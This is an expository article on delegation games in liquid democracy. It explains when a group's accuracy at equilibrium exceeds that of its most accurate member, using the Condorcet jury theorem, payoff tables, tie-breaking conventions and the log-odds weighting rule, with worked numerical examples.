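# Group accuracy at equilibrium in delegation games: when the group beats its most accurate member

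## Voting with votes that can be passed on

A delegation game is a mathematical model of a group that votes on a yes-or-no question. Each member either votes directly or passes their vote to another member, who may pass it on again along with their own. Members who vote directly cast all the votes they hold, and the answer with more votes wins. The model grew out of liquid democracy, a family of voting schemes that the German Pirate Party, among others, has used for internal decisions.

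When the question has a correct answer, the group's accuracy is the probability that this answer wins. Delegation can raise accuracy, since members who know little can give their votes to members who know more. It can also lower accuracy if one member ends up with most of the votes, because the others cannot outvote that member's mistakes. Who receives the votes depends on what each member wants, so we need to know how accurate the group becomes when every member delegates as suits them best, and in particular whether it is then more accurate than its most accurate member would be alone.

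### One question, one right answer

Zhang and Grossi (2022), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, model a finite number of agents who must accept or reject a proposal. One of the two choices is right, and before anyone votes, both are equally likely to be right. Each agent has an accuracy, $q$, between 0.5 (no better than chance) and 1 (always right). This is the probability that the agent makes the right choice, and it is the same whether the right choice is to accept or to reject.

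The agents' errors are independent, so one agent being wrong does not change the probability that another is. Two agents with accuracy 0.9 are therefore both wrong only one time in a hundred. Much of what a group can gain by voting depends on this assumption, because it makes it likely that some members will be right when others are wrong.

### Chains, gurus and lost votes

Suppose that five agents, A to E, stand in a row and each knows only the agents next to them. This pattern of acquaintance is the network, and it matters because agents can delegate only to agents they know. One way things might turn out is this:

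```
A → B → C ← D     E
```

In a group of five agents, A delegates to B, B and D delegate to C, and C and E vote in person. A delegation profile is the full list of these choices. In the literature, a guru is an agent who votes in person, so C is the guru of A, B and D. The path from A through B to C is a delegation chain. C has a weight of four, counting C's own vote, and E has a weight of one. C therefore outvotes E whenever they disagree, which makes C a dictator, so the group is right exactly when C is right.

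Now suppose A has an accuracy of 0.7, B 0.6 and C 0.9. A does better by delegating to B, even though B is the less accurate of the two, because B passes A's vote on to C, who is right nine times in ten. Only the accuracy of A's guru, C, counts for A, although A doesn't know C.

If C delegates to D instead of voting, C's vote goes to D and D's goes back to C, so neither is counted. A and B lose their votes too, because their chain leads into the same loop. E is now the only guru and decides the outcome with a single vote. Zhang and Grossi count weights this way, so the weights in a profile with a delegation cycle add up to less than the number of agents.

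People who run liquid democracy platforms object to this picture of cycles. On LiquidFeedback, the software that the Pirate Party used, a standing delegation applies only when its owner doesn't vote, so a loop among friends loses votes only when none of them votes. Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026), in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, proved that under mild assumptions voters who don't know who will turn up form such loops at equilibrium. However, the voters in their model want a representative with similar political views rather than an accurate one. In the games about accuracy, each agent must either vote or delegate in a single decision, so a cycle does lose votes.

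### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic reason to expect a group to do better than its members is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In its modern form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

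When each voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote among three voters is right with probability 0.648, among five with probability 0.683, and among 101 with probability about 0.98. The probability approaches 1 as the group grows because the votes behave like repeated tosses of a coin that gives the correct answer with probability 0.6. Over many tosses, the share of correct answers settles near 0.6, and any share above one half gives a correct majority.

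Without the theorem's premise of equal accuracy, a majority can be less accurate than its best member. If one agent has accuracy 0.9 and two others have accuracy 0.6, the majority of the three is right with probability 0.792, so the group would do better to let the first agent decide. Delegation causes a separate problem, even among equally accurate agents, because a guru with four votes contributes one judgement counted four times. The theorem's gains come from adding judgements, and a profile in which 100 agents delegate to one guru contains only one judgement.

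Independence is the more doubtful premise in practice. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they may still have seen the same misleading witness or sat in the same overheated room. Shared influences like these usually make voters right or wrong together. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether a single number can describe a voter's accuracy. It considers voters who must delegate before a public report, such as an audit, makes some of them more reliable and others less. Delegating to whoever has the higher average accuracy can then leave the group worse off than if nobody had delegated. Results that assume each voter has a single, independent accuracy therefore apply most safely where voters draw on separate evidence.

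### From proxy voting to delegation games

The idea of transferable votes long predates the game theory about it. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed letting parliamentary candidates transfer the votes they received to other candidates. *The Origins of Liquid Democracy* (Behrens, 2017) traces later proposals. In 1967 Gordon Tullock suggested letting citizens choose between representing themselves and naming a representative. Two years later James Miller, who expected every home to have a computer console soon, added the right to withdraw a proxy at any moment. Rob Lanphier's proposal for the internet, from about 1995, let people name different stewards for different subjects.

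None of the three explicitly allowed delegates to pass on the votes they received. Behrens thinks Ford (2002) may have been the first to add this step, in *Delegative Democracy*. Green-Armytage worked out a similar scheme a few years later and defended it on the grounds that "accuracy of representation is roughly transitive". If B represents A well and C represents B well, C will probably represent A tolerably well, even if A has never heard of C.

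Research on such schemes has since split into many models that are hard to compare. *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a 2026 survey by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, sorts 38 papers by their modelling choices, including whether voters are strategic, meaning that they delegate to get something they want. In 2018, Anson Kahng and colleagues compared delegation with direct voting using voters who simply follow a rule for picking a delegate. Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner introduced the strategic version in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2019). They coined the term "delegation game" and asked when it is rational for a voter to delegate.

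Their model is a little more general than the one with a single right answer, because the best answer can differ from agent to agent. Green-Armytage's presumption can then fail badly, as they show with an example. Three agents have accuracies of 0.5001, 0.51 and 0.61. The same answer is best for agents 1 and 2 with probability 0.55, and likewise for agents 2 and 3, but for agents 1 and 3 with probability only 0.1. Agent 1 gains slightly by delegating to agent 2 (from 0.5001 to 0.501), and agent 2 gains slightly by delegating to agent 3 (from 0.51 to 0.511). But if both delegate, agent 3 votes for what is best for agent 1 with probability 0.412, which is worse than a coin toss.

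Nothing like this can happen when one answer is right for everybody, because a guru with accuracy 0.9 then gives a 0.9 chance of being right to every agent whose vote is passed to them, directly or through others. Bloembergen and colleagues call this the homogeneous case, and it is the one that connects their game to Condorcet's theorem.

### When each would rather the other voted

In the 2019 game, voting takes effort, such as reading up on the question. An agent who votes receives their own accuracy minus this effort. An agent who delegates receives their guru's accuracy and spends no effort. An agent in a delegation cycle receives 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss, because their delegation passes on no information about the right answer.

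Take two agents who can delegate to each other. Let agent 1 have accuracy 0.8 and agent 2 accuracy 0.7, and let voting cost each of them 0.15. (The game is from Bloembergen and colleagues, who leave it in symbols; these values are chosen to satisfy their conditions.) The payoffs, with agent 1's given first, are:

| | Agent 2 votes | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 votes** | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.80 |
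| **Agent 1 delegates** | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 |

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could gain by changing only their own choice. Both agents voting is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could delegate and get 0.70 instead of 0.65. Both delegating is not one either, because either agent would do better by switching to voting. Agent 1 voting and agent 2 delegating is an equilibrium, because agent 1 would drop from 0.65 to 0.50 by switching, and agent 2 from 0.80 to 0.55. The reverse is also an equilibrium. Agent 2 would rather delegate while agent 1 votes, but still gets 0.55 by voting, compared with 0.50 if the two delegate to each other.

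So the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and each agent prefers the one where the other votes. This is called an anti-coordination game, since the players need to do different things. The game has this structure only if each agent's accuracy minus effort is above 0.5 and below the other agent's accuracy. The group decides correctly with probability 0.8 when agent 1 is the guru and only 0.7 when agent 2 is, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't favour the better outcome.

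The worse equilibrium exists only because voting has a cost. Without that cost, agent 1 would never give up an accuracy of 0.8 for one of 0.7, so the only equilibrium would have agent 1 voting and agent 2 delegating. Zhang and Grossi remove the cost and make a cycle worth 0 instead of 0.5 to the agents in it.

Equilibrium analysis assumes that agents know a lot about one another, including the accuracies of agents far away in the network. Bloembergen and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations with 250 agents who knew only their neighbours' accuracies and all chose once, simultaneously. With an average voting cost of just 0.025, up to half of the agents ended up in delegation cycles when the network was dense. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the bottom right cell of the table, where everybody counts on somebody else to vote. When the agents took turns and could revise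 their choices, they reached an equilibrium in every run.

### What to compare an equilibrium with

Whether an equilibrium is good depends on what it is compared with, and the literature has used more than one benchmark. The simplest is the accuracy of the group's most accurate member, written $q^*$. A group that can't beat $q^*$ gains no accuracy by deciding together.

Work on liquid democracy usually compares delegation with direct voting, in which everyone casts one vote in person and the simple majority decides. Gilbert and colleagues define the "gain" as the accuracy with delegation minus the accuracy of direct voting, and they want any sensible delegation scheme to avoid a large negative gain in large groups. Direct voting is a demanding benchmark when there are many voters. In the simulations with 250 agents, it was right practically every time, which left delegation almost no room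 to improve on it.

Zhang and Grossi also compare equilibria with the best possible delegation structure, which a planner who knew everyone's accuracy would impose. As long as the network connects everyone, this structure is at least as accurate as both direct voting and the best single agent, since the planner could have everyone vote directly or route every vote to the most accurate member.

These comparisons can give different results even in tiny groups. If both agents in the two-player game vote and a coin settles their disagreements, they are right with probability 0.75. The equilibrium with agent 1 as guru has accuracy 0.8, which is better than direct voting, equal to the best single agent, and the highest that any structure could achieve. The equilibrium with agent 2 as guru has accuracy 0.7, which is below all three benchmarks. With three agents of accuracy 0.7 each, direct voting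 gives 0.784, well above the best single agent, and no delegation could improve on it. A claim that delegation "helps" therefore means little without a stated baseline.

Three larger groups illustrate the possibilities. The first, from Zhang and Grossi, has five agents with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so three weak members outnumber two strong ones. The second has nine agents who hardly differ, one at 0.75 and eight at 0.7. The third has seven agents, five at 0.9 and two at 0.6, and completes an example in which Zhang and Grossi specify only the five strong members.

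## Measuring welfare by the accuracy of the group

### Adding up the winning coalitions

With several gurus, the probability that the group decides correctly depends on which of them are right at the same time. A coalition is any set of gurus, and it wins if its members hold more votes than all the other gurus together. The group is right whenever the gurus who vote correctly form a winning coalition. Its accuracy is therefore the sum, over all winning coalitions, of the probability that exactly those gurus are right. Zhang and Grossi write this as

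$$q_{\mathbf{d}} = \sum_{C \in W(\mathbf{d})} \; \prod_{i \in C} q_i \prod_{i \in G \setminus C} (1-q_i)$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the delegation profile, $G$ is the set of gurus and $W(\mathbf{d})$ is the set of winning coalitions. Multiplying the individual probabilities is legitimate only because the gurus err independently. A delegator's own accuracy does not appear in the formula, since a delegator casts no vote.

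In the group with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, if the fourth agent delegates to the first and the fifth to the second, three gurus remain, with weights 2, 2 and 1 and accuracies 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Winning takes three of the five votes, so an option wins exactly when at least two gurus vote for it.

| Gurus who are right | Their votes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324 |
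| First and third | 3 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054 |
| Second and third | 3 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054 |
| All three | 5 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486 |

The group is correct with probability 0.918, slightly more than the 0.9 of the best single agent. The extra 0.018 comes from the third guru, whose vote decides when the two strong gurus disagree. The strong gurus are both right with probability 0.81 and disagree with probability 0.18. The third guru is correct with probability 0.6, which adds 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108 to the 0.81.

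The weights affect the group's accuracy only by determining which gurus can outvote the others. In the 2021 version of their paper, Zhang and Grossi get the same 0.918 from weights of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5, because any two of those gurus also outvote the third. But if the third guru delegates to the first, the first has three of the five votes and the accuracy drops to 0.9.

Three gurus can be right or wrong in eight combinations, and each additional guru doubles that number, so thirty gurus have more than a billion. For their simulations with 30 agents, Zhang and Grossi therefore estimated group accuracy from a random sample of 5,368,709 coalitions per calculation. When nobody splits a vote, one can compute group accuracy in roughly $n^2$ steps for $n$ agents by going through the gurus one by one and tracking only the probability of each total of correct votes so far. Split votes can produce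 too many different totals for this method to work.

### When the votes are tied

Two gurus with equal weights and the same accuracy $q$ tie whenever they disagree, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. If a fair coin settles the tie, the group is right with probability

$$q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2q(1-q) = q.$$

So a second guru who is exactly as good as the first adds nothing. (If the two differ, the coin gives the mean of their accuracies.) Counting every tie as a correct decision gives $1-(1-q)^2$ instead, as if the group went wrong only when both gurus did. For gurus with one vote each and an accuracy of 0.9, the possible conventions give these figures:

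| Number of gurus | Ties count as correct | Fair coin | Ties count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.972 |

Under the first convention, two gurus appear to be better than three, but the pair's whole advantage comes from that convention. The result is absurd, because the third guru adds another independent judgement.

The literature has not settled on one convention for ties. Zhang and Grossi (2021) let a coalition win if it has at least as many votes as the rest, so both sides of a tie win and the group always counts as right. Gilbert and colleagues (2026) also resolve ties in favour of the truth. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) requires more than half of the votes to be correct, which makes a tie a failure. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, allow any tie-breaking rule. When a large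 electorate has many gurus with similar weights, ties are rare and the choice of rule hardly matters. In a small group, it can determine whether two equally accurate agents who hold all the votes between them are more accurate than one of them alone. A fair coin is the safest choice for that comparison, because it doesn't credit the pair with a judgement that neither of them made.

Ties can occur even with an odd number of agents. Two agents can share five votes equally, with 2.5 each, or a loop can remove a vote from the count. The 2022 published version of Zhang and Grossi's paper contains a tie of the second kind, in the same group of five. A loop removes one vote on average, which leaves weights of 2 for the first agent (accuracy 0.9), 1 for the second (0.9) and 1 for the third (0.6), so the first agent ties with the other two together. Their rule picks one of the tied coalitions at random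 and adds it to the winning ones. They assume that the second and third agents are picked, which gives a group accuracy of 0.918. Picking the first agent would give 0.900, and a fair coin gives 0.909.

That example also depends on how one treats agents who delegate by chance. Two of the agents each choose between voting and delegating with probability one half, so the weights 2, 1 and 1 are averages over four equally likely profiles. Two of these profiles have an accuracy of 0.9 and one has 0.918. The fourth has an accuracy of only 0.6, because the second agent's vote disappears in a loop and the third agent outvotes the first by two to one. The mean of the four is about 0.83, well below the 0.909 that the averaged weights give. Kahng and colleagues use the mean over profiles, drawing a profile first and then letting its gurus vote. The higher figure is correct only if the gurus cast the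 averaged weights. The two methods agree when every agent makes a definite choice.

### Average accuracy and summed utility

Bloembergen and colleagues judge a profile by its average accuracy, which is the mean, over all agents, of the accuracy of each agent's guru. A guru with two votes counts twice, and agents in a loop count as 0.5. The profile with weights 2, 2 and 1 has an average accuracy of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/5 = 0.84 and a group accuracy of 0.918.

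Average accuracy is the probability that the group would be right if it drew one of its votes at random and followed it. Some institutions work roughly like this. Zhang and Grossi mention blockchain protocols such as Tezos, which use random dictatorships and let participants delegate their stakes. Under a random draw, one agent's correct vote cannot make up for another's mistake, whereas under majority rule it often does.

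When there is one right answer for everybody, average accuracy cannot exceed $q^*$, the accuracy of the best agent, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. Sending every vote to the best agent therefore always maximises average accuracy. Group accuracy is needed to test whether a group can beat its best member.

The other obvious candidate is the sum of the agents' utilities, where the effort of voting counts against those who vote. Bloembergen and colleagues connect it to average accuracy by an identity:

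$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{\text{sum of utilities} + \text{total effort of those who vote}}{n}$$

Adding the total effort to the sum of the utilities gives the sum of the accuracies. If voting takes no effort, the two sums rank all profiles in the same order.

When voting takes effort, total utility and average accuracy can rank outcomes differently. In the two-agent game with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 and an effort of 0.15 each, total utility is 0.65 + 0.55 = 1.20 when both agents vote and 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.25 when the less accurate agent votes for both. Adding the effort back and dividing by two shows that average accuracy falls from (1.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.75 to (1.25 + 0.15)/2 = 0.70. Total utility rises because delegating saves 0.15 in effort and loses only 0.10 in combined accuracy.

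Average accuracy and group accuracy can also move in opposite directions, even when voting is free. The figures below, calculated from the definitions, compare direct voting with a profile in which one of the most accurate agents receives every vote. The two measures are equal when there is a single guru, so the last column gives both.

| Group | Average accuracy, direct voting | Group accuracy, direct voting | Both measures, one best agent as guru |
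|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents (two at 0.9, three at 0.6) | 0.720 | 0.877 | 0.900 |
| Nine agents (one at 0.75, eight at 0.7) | 0.706 | 0.908 | 0.750 |
| Seven agents (five at 0.9, two at 0.6) | 0.814 | 0.983 | 0.900 |

The first group's accuracy under direct voting is the sum of the probabilities that it is right in each of three cases. Both strong agents are right with probability 0.81, and the group is then right if at least one of the three weak agents is right (0.936). Exactly one strong agent is right with probability 0.18, and at least two weak agents must then be right (0.648). Both strong agents are wrong with probability 0.01, and all three weak agents must then be right (0.216). Multiplying the two probabilities in each case and adding the results gives 0.758 + 0.117 + 0.002, or about 0.877.

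In that group, handing all the votes to a strong agent improves both measures. In the group of nine, it raises average accuracy from 0.706 to 0.75 but cuts group accuracy from 0.908 to 0.75. The accuracy of each of the eight delegators rises slightly, from 0.7 to 0.75, but the group now relies on one judgement instead of nine independent ones.

Because of this disagreement, "gain" has two meanings. Kahng and colleagues use it for the change in group accuracy, whereas Bloembergen and colleagues use it for the change in average accuracy at the worst equilibrium. When the 0.75 agent holds all nine votes, the gain is about −0.158 in the first sense and +0.044 in the second, so a reader comparing results from the two papers has to check which is meant.

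The same thing can happen in larger groups. Kahng and colleagues describe a star-shaped network in which the central voter has an accuracy of 4/5, and everyone else has an accuracy of 2/3 and knows only the centre. If all of them delegate to the centre, average accuracy rises from about 0.67 to 0.8. But if everyone voted directly, the probability of a correct majority would approach 1 as the group grows. Bloembergen and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 250 agents, in the runs where voting took no effort and everyone chose once. As the network became denser, agents found better gurus and average accuracy rose, but the number of gurus fell steeply and so did the probability of a correct majority.

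### Which measure suits which voters

Group accuracy is a fair measure of welfare when everyone is bound by the same decision and wants the same thing from it. Kahng and colleagues imagine a country that must choose between two economic policies and agrees to judge them by GDP ten years later. One policy is then better by that measure, regardless of what the voters think. Since all citizens get the winning policy, the group's accuracy is also each citizen's chance of getting the better one. It makes no difference to them whether the vote they delegated was correct.

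Zhang and Grossi measure social welfare by group accuracy, as they state in the 2021 version. But the agents in their game pursue only the accuracy of their own gurus, so welfare here is not the sum of the players' payoffs, which is the usual definition in game theory. This seems the right choice if the vote exists to produce a good decision, but it means that every player can be fully satisfied in a profile with low welfare. In the group of nine, for example, an agent who cares only about their own guru's accuracy is satisfied when the 0.75 agent decides everything.

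Average accuracy suits people who care about how well their own vote expresses what is best for them. Bloembergen and colleagues describe their agents this way, as wanting to pass on their own interest faithfully rather than maximise the chance that it wins. Their general model has no common truth, so there may be no "correct" majority whose probability could be calculated, but average accuracy still makes sense. It can also reveal bad delegations. In their three-agent example, two delegations that look sensible leave agent 1 less accurate than a coin toss, and the average drops from 0.540 under direct voting to 0.511.

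Average accuracy doesn't measure who gets their way. If 51 voters want one policy, 49 want another, and all of them vote in line with their interests, average accuracy is 1 and 49 people lose. Summed utility has the same limitation, though it accounts for the time people spend on politics. Summed utility is a reasonable measure for a club whose members would rather not spend time reading the accounts. It is much less suitable when the decision also affects outsiders, who gain nothing from the effort that the voters save.

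When voters have political positions and there is no common truth, a model can measure representation by distance. Brill and colleagues place voters on a line from 0 to 1. A voter's utility is the largest distance they would tolerate minus the actual distance to whoever ends up casting their vote, and welfare is the expected sum of these utilities. With a tolerance of 0.25, a delegate 0.1 away gives the voter a utility of 0.15, and a lost vote gives 0. Welfare does not depend on the outcome of the election. According to the survey by Grossi and colleagues, many models of liquid democracy describe only how votes get delegated, not the vote that follows. Group accuracy cannot be calculated in such models.

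*Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) models elections in which some voters want whichever candidate suits the true state of the world, while partisans want the same candidate in every state. Real electorates probably contain both kinds of voter. Higher group accuracy is good for the first kind, but it is good for partisans only in states where their candidate is the right one, so treating accuracy as the welfare of the whole electorate would ignore partisans' preferences.

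Individual and collective success also differ when there is no common truth. Green-Armytage, whose work Kahng and colleagues summarise, defined a voter's "expressive loss" as the squared distance between the voter's position and the vote cast on their behalf. Delegation can only reduce this loss in this model. The "systematic loss" is the squared distance between the median vote and the median position, and Green-Armytage noted that it can arise when votes are correlated. If many people choose the same delegate, each may be closer to the delegate's vote than to the vote they would have cast themselves, but the delegate's mistakes shift all their votes in the same direction.

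## When a weighted majority beats its most accurate member

Once everyone has decided whether to vote or delegate, the group's accuracy depends only on the gurus' weights and accuracies. We can therefore ask which weights would be best without considering how they arose. A simple condition on the members' accuracies determines whether the best weights make the group more accurate than its most accurate member.

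### The log-odds rule

An agent with accuracy $q$ has odds of $q/(1-q)$, the probability that they are right divided by the probability that they are wrong. An agent with accuracy 0.9 has odds of 9, because they are right nine times for every mistake. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The table uses natural logarithms, but any base gives the same proportions.

| Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
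|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Group accuracy is highest when each agent's weight is proportional to their log-odds of being correct. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved this for people who share a goal but differ in how well they can tell which option serves it, such as the department heads of a firm. Lloyd Shapley had derived the same rule in 1979. According to Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, he was prompted by an example of Grofman's, in which two members have an accuracy of 0.9 and three have an accuracy of 0.6. Zhang and Grossi use the same example. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*,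 acknowledge that the theorem already existed in pattern recognition and automata theory, and they cite a version from 1961.

The proof considers one possible division of the votes at a time. Suppose the members of a set $S$ vote for one answer and everyone else, the set $T$, votes for the other. Either $S$ is right and $T$ is wrong, or the reverse. Since both answers were equally likely to be right before the vote, the group should adopt the answer of $S$ if

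$$\prod_{i \in S} q_i \prod_{j \in T} (1-q_j) \; > \; \prod_{i \in S} (1-q_i) \prod_{j \in T} q_j .$$

Dividing both sides by every agent's probability of being wrong turns this into a comparison of odds:

$$\prod_{i \in S} \frac{q_i}{1-q_i} \; > \; \prod_{j \in T} \frac{q_j}{1-q_j}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the group should adopt the answer of $S$ exactly when the log-odds in $S$ add up to more than those in $T$. A majority vote weighted by log-odds makes the best choice for every possible division of the votes, so no other rule can do better.

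The odds also measure how likely a given result is to be right. If one agent with accuracy 0.9 votes against two with accuracy 0.6, the odds that the single agent is right are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. Grofman and colleagues describe the rule as a restatement of Bayes' theorem, with each vote as a piece of evidence.

They also call it counterintuitive that an agent's weight depends only on that agent's own accuracy. A member with accuracy 0.8 has a weight of 1.39 in every group, even though that may be enough to decide the outcome alone in one group and too little to affect it in another.

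If one answer is more likely to be right before anyone votes, the weights stay the same but the threshold for winning changes. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group that is wary of constitutional amendments and therefore requires more than half of the weighted vote to pass one. If members' errors are not independent, the best weights could be different.

In Grofman's group of five, the two strong members have a combined weight of 4.39 and the three weak ones 1.22. The strong members therefore get their way whenever they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and the majority of the three weak members decides. That majority is right with probability 0.648, so the group's accuracy is

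$$0.81 + 0.18 \times 0.648 = 0.92664,$$

compared with 0.9 for its best member. If a single weak member broke the ties, as in the profile with weights 2, 2 and 1, the accuracy would be only 0.918.

Many other weights give the same result because they produce the same winning coalitions. Shapley and Grofman list several, including 0.47 for each strong member and 0.02 for each weak one. The smallest whole numbers that work are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. These add up to seven, but the group has five votes, so it can reach 0.92664 by delegation only if members can split their votes.

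### When one member should decide alone

The log-odds rule also determines when a group can beat its best member. If the best member's log-odds exceed the sum of everyone else's, the rule makes that member a dictator. The group's accuracy then equals the best member's accuracy, $q^*$, and no other way of counting the votes could raise it.

Now suppose the best member's log-odds are smaller than that sum. Consider the case in which everybody else votes against the best member. The others are then more likely to be right, so the log-odds rule sides with them and gains accuracy over following the best member. It never loses accuracy in any other case, because it always picks the answer that is at least as likely to be right. The group can therefore beat its best member exactly when

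$$\log\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} \; < \; \sum_{\text{others}} \log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i},$$

or equivalently when the best member's odds are below the product of the others' odds. If the two sides are equal, the others are exactly as credible together as the best member is alone, and the group can only match $q^*$. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, uses the same comparison in an analysis of how online organisations should allocate voting rights.

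Any group meets the condition if its two best members are equally accurate and a third is better than chance, because the two best members cancel out in the comparison and the third decides it.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a large gain. An expert with accuracy 0.9 has odds of 9, while a colleague with accuracy 0.6 has odds of 1.5. It takes six such colleagues to outweigh the expert, since $1.5^5$ is about 7.6 and $1.5^6$ about 11.4. The group should overrule the expert only when all six disagree with the expert, which raises accuracy from 0.9 to about 0.901. Giving all seven members equal votes would instead lower accuracy to 0.793.

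### Majorities of three

In a group of three, equal votes are enough. Call the accuracies $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $a$ the highest. The simple majority differs from the best member only when the other two both vote against that member. The majority gains if the other two are right and loses if they are wrong, so the change in accuracy from following the majority instead of the best member is

$$(1-a)\,bc \; - \; a\,(1-b)(1-c).$$

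This is positive exactly when

$$\frac{a}{1-a} \; < \; \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

For a group of three to beat its best member, that member's odds of being correct must be below the product of the other two members' odds. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan state a condition in terms of log-odds in *Are Two Better than One?* (2017), and for three members their condition is the same as the general condition for beating the best member. If no member outweighs the other two together, any two can outvote the third, so weighting votes by log-odds gives the same result as simple majority rule. A group of three that can beat its best member therefore does as well as possible with one vote each.

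For a 0.9 agent with two colleagues of equal accuracy, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of each colleague | Product of their odds (compare with 9) | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 0.792 |
| 0.7 | 5.44 | 0.868 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 0.900 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.928 |

The break-even point is exactly 0.75, but the result doesn't depend only on the colleagues' average accuracy. Colleagues with accuracies 0.85 and 0.65 also average 0.75, yet their odds multiply to 10.5, and the majority of the three is right with probability 0.908.

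Shapley and Grofman use another group of three to show how suddenly the best rule can change. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third member should decide alone. If the first member's accuracy rises to 0.65, simple majority rule becomes best and is right with probability 0.719. The best rule changes when the first member's accuracy passes about 0.609. At that point, simple majority and the third member are both right with probability 0.70, so the group's accuracy doesn't jump.

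### One vote each in larger groups

For a larger odd group, simple majority rule is the best rule if every possible majority has greater total log-odds than the minority it defeats. It is enough to compare the weakest possible majority, the $(n+1)/2$ least accurate members of a group of $n$, with the $(n-1)/2$ most accurate members.

In the group of nine, with one member at 0.75 and eight at 0.7, the weakest majority has five members with accuracy 0.7 and combined log-odds of 4.24. The other four members have combined log-odds of 3.64, so one vote each is the best rule.

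The group with five members at 0.9 and two at 0.6 fails this test. Three strong members have combined log-odds of 6.59, which outweighs the 5.21 of the other two strong members and the two weak ones, even though those four are the majority. The best rule is therefore a simple majority among the five strong members. The weak members have positive weights under the log-odds rule, but these are too small to change the outcome. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers both this kind of case, where the best rule is a majority among only the most competent members, and the case where everyone should have an equal vote.

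| Group | Best member | One vote each | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents (two at 0.9, three at 0.6) | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.927 |
| Nine agents (one at 0.75, eight at 0.7) | 0.750 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Seven agents (five at 0.9, two at 0.6) | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.991 |

The group of five is the only one in which one vote each does worse than the best member. To see where it goes wrong, start with three members, two at 0.9 and one at 0.6, whose majority is right with probability 0.918. Adding the other two weak members can change the outcome only if both vote against a majority of two to one. Let $A$ be the probability that exactly one of the original three is right, and $B$ the probability that exactly two are. Adding members with accuracies $b$ and $c$ changes the group's accuracy by

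$$bc\,A - (1-b)(1-c)\,B.$$

Here $A$ is 0.078 and $B$ is 0.432, so adding two members with accuracy 0.6 changes the group's accuracy by 0.36 × 0.078 − 0.16 × 0.432, or about −0.041, from 0.918 to 0.877.

The same formula works for any odd group if $A$ is the probability that it falls one correct vote short of a majority and $B$ the probability that it has a correct majority of one. The two newcomers help when the product of their odds exceeds $B/A$. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that $B/A$ is never larger than the odds of the most accurate existing member, so two newcomers always help if the product of their odds exceeds that member's odds. For example, newcomers with accuracies 0.6 and 0.65 improve any odd group whose members all have accuracy 0.7, even though they lower its average accuracy.

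With log-odds weights, adding a member who is better than chance can never reduce accuracy, because that member can always be given a weight of zero. With equal votes, adding such a member can reduce accuracy. Strnad calls this the flooding danger and proves that repeatedly adding suitably weak voters can bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 0.5, even if every newcomer is independent and better than chance.

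Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, prove that if nobody's accuracy is below 0.5, a simple majority under direct voting is at least as accurate as both the mean and the median member, though not necessarily as its most accurate member. For the mean, their argument starts with a group in which everyone has the same accuracy, where Condorcet's theorem applies. They then raise one member's accuracy and lower that of a less accurate member by the same amount. As long as nobody falls below 0.5, this cannot make the majority less accurate.

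A majority can be less accurate than the group's average member if some members are worse than chance. Feld and Grofman give the example of a group with accuracies 1, 0.51, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35. The mean accuracy is 0.512, but the majority is right with probability 0.508.

### Equally accurate voters

If all voters have the same accuracy $q$, strictly between 0.5 and 1, the group is more accurate than each of its members under any weights that rule out both ties and a dictator.

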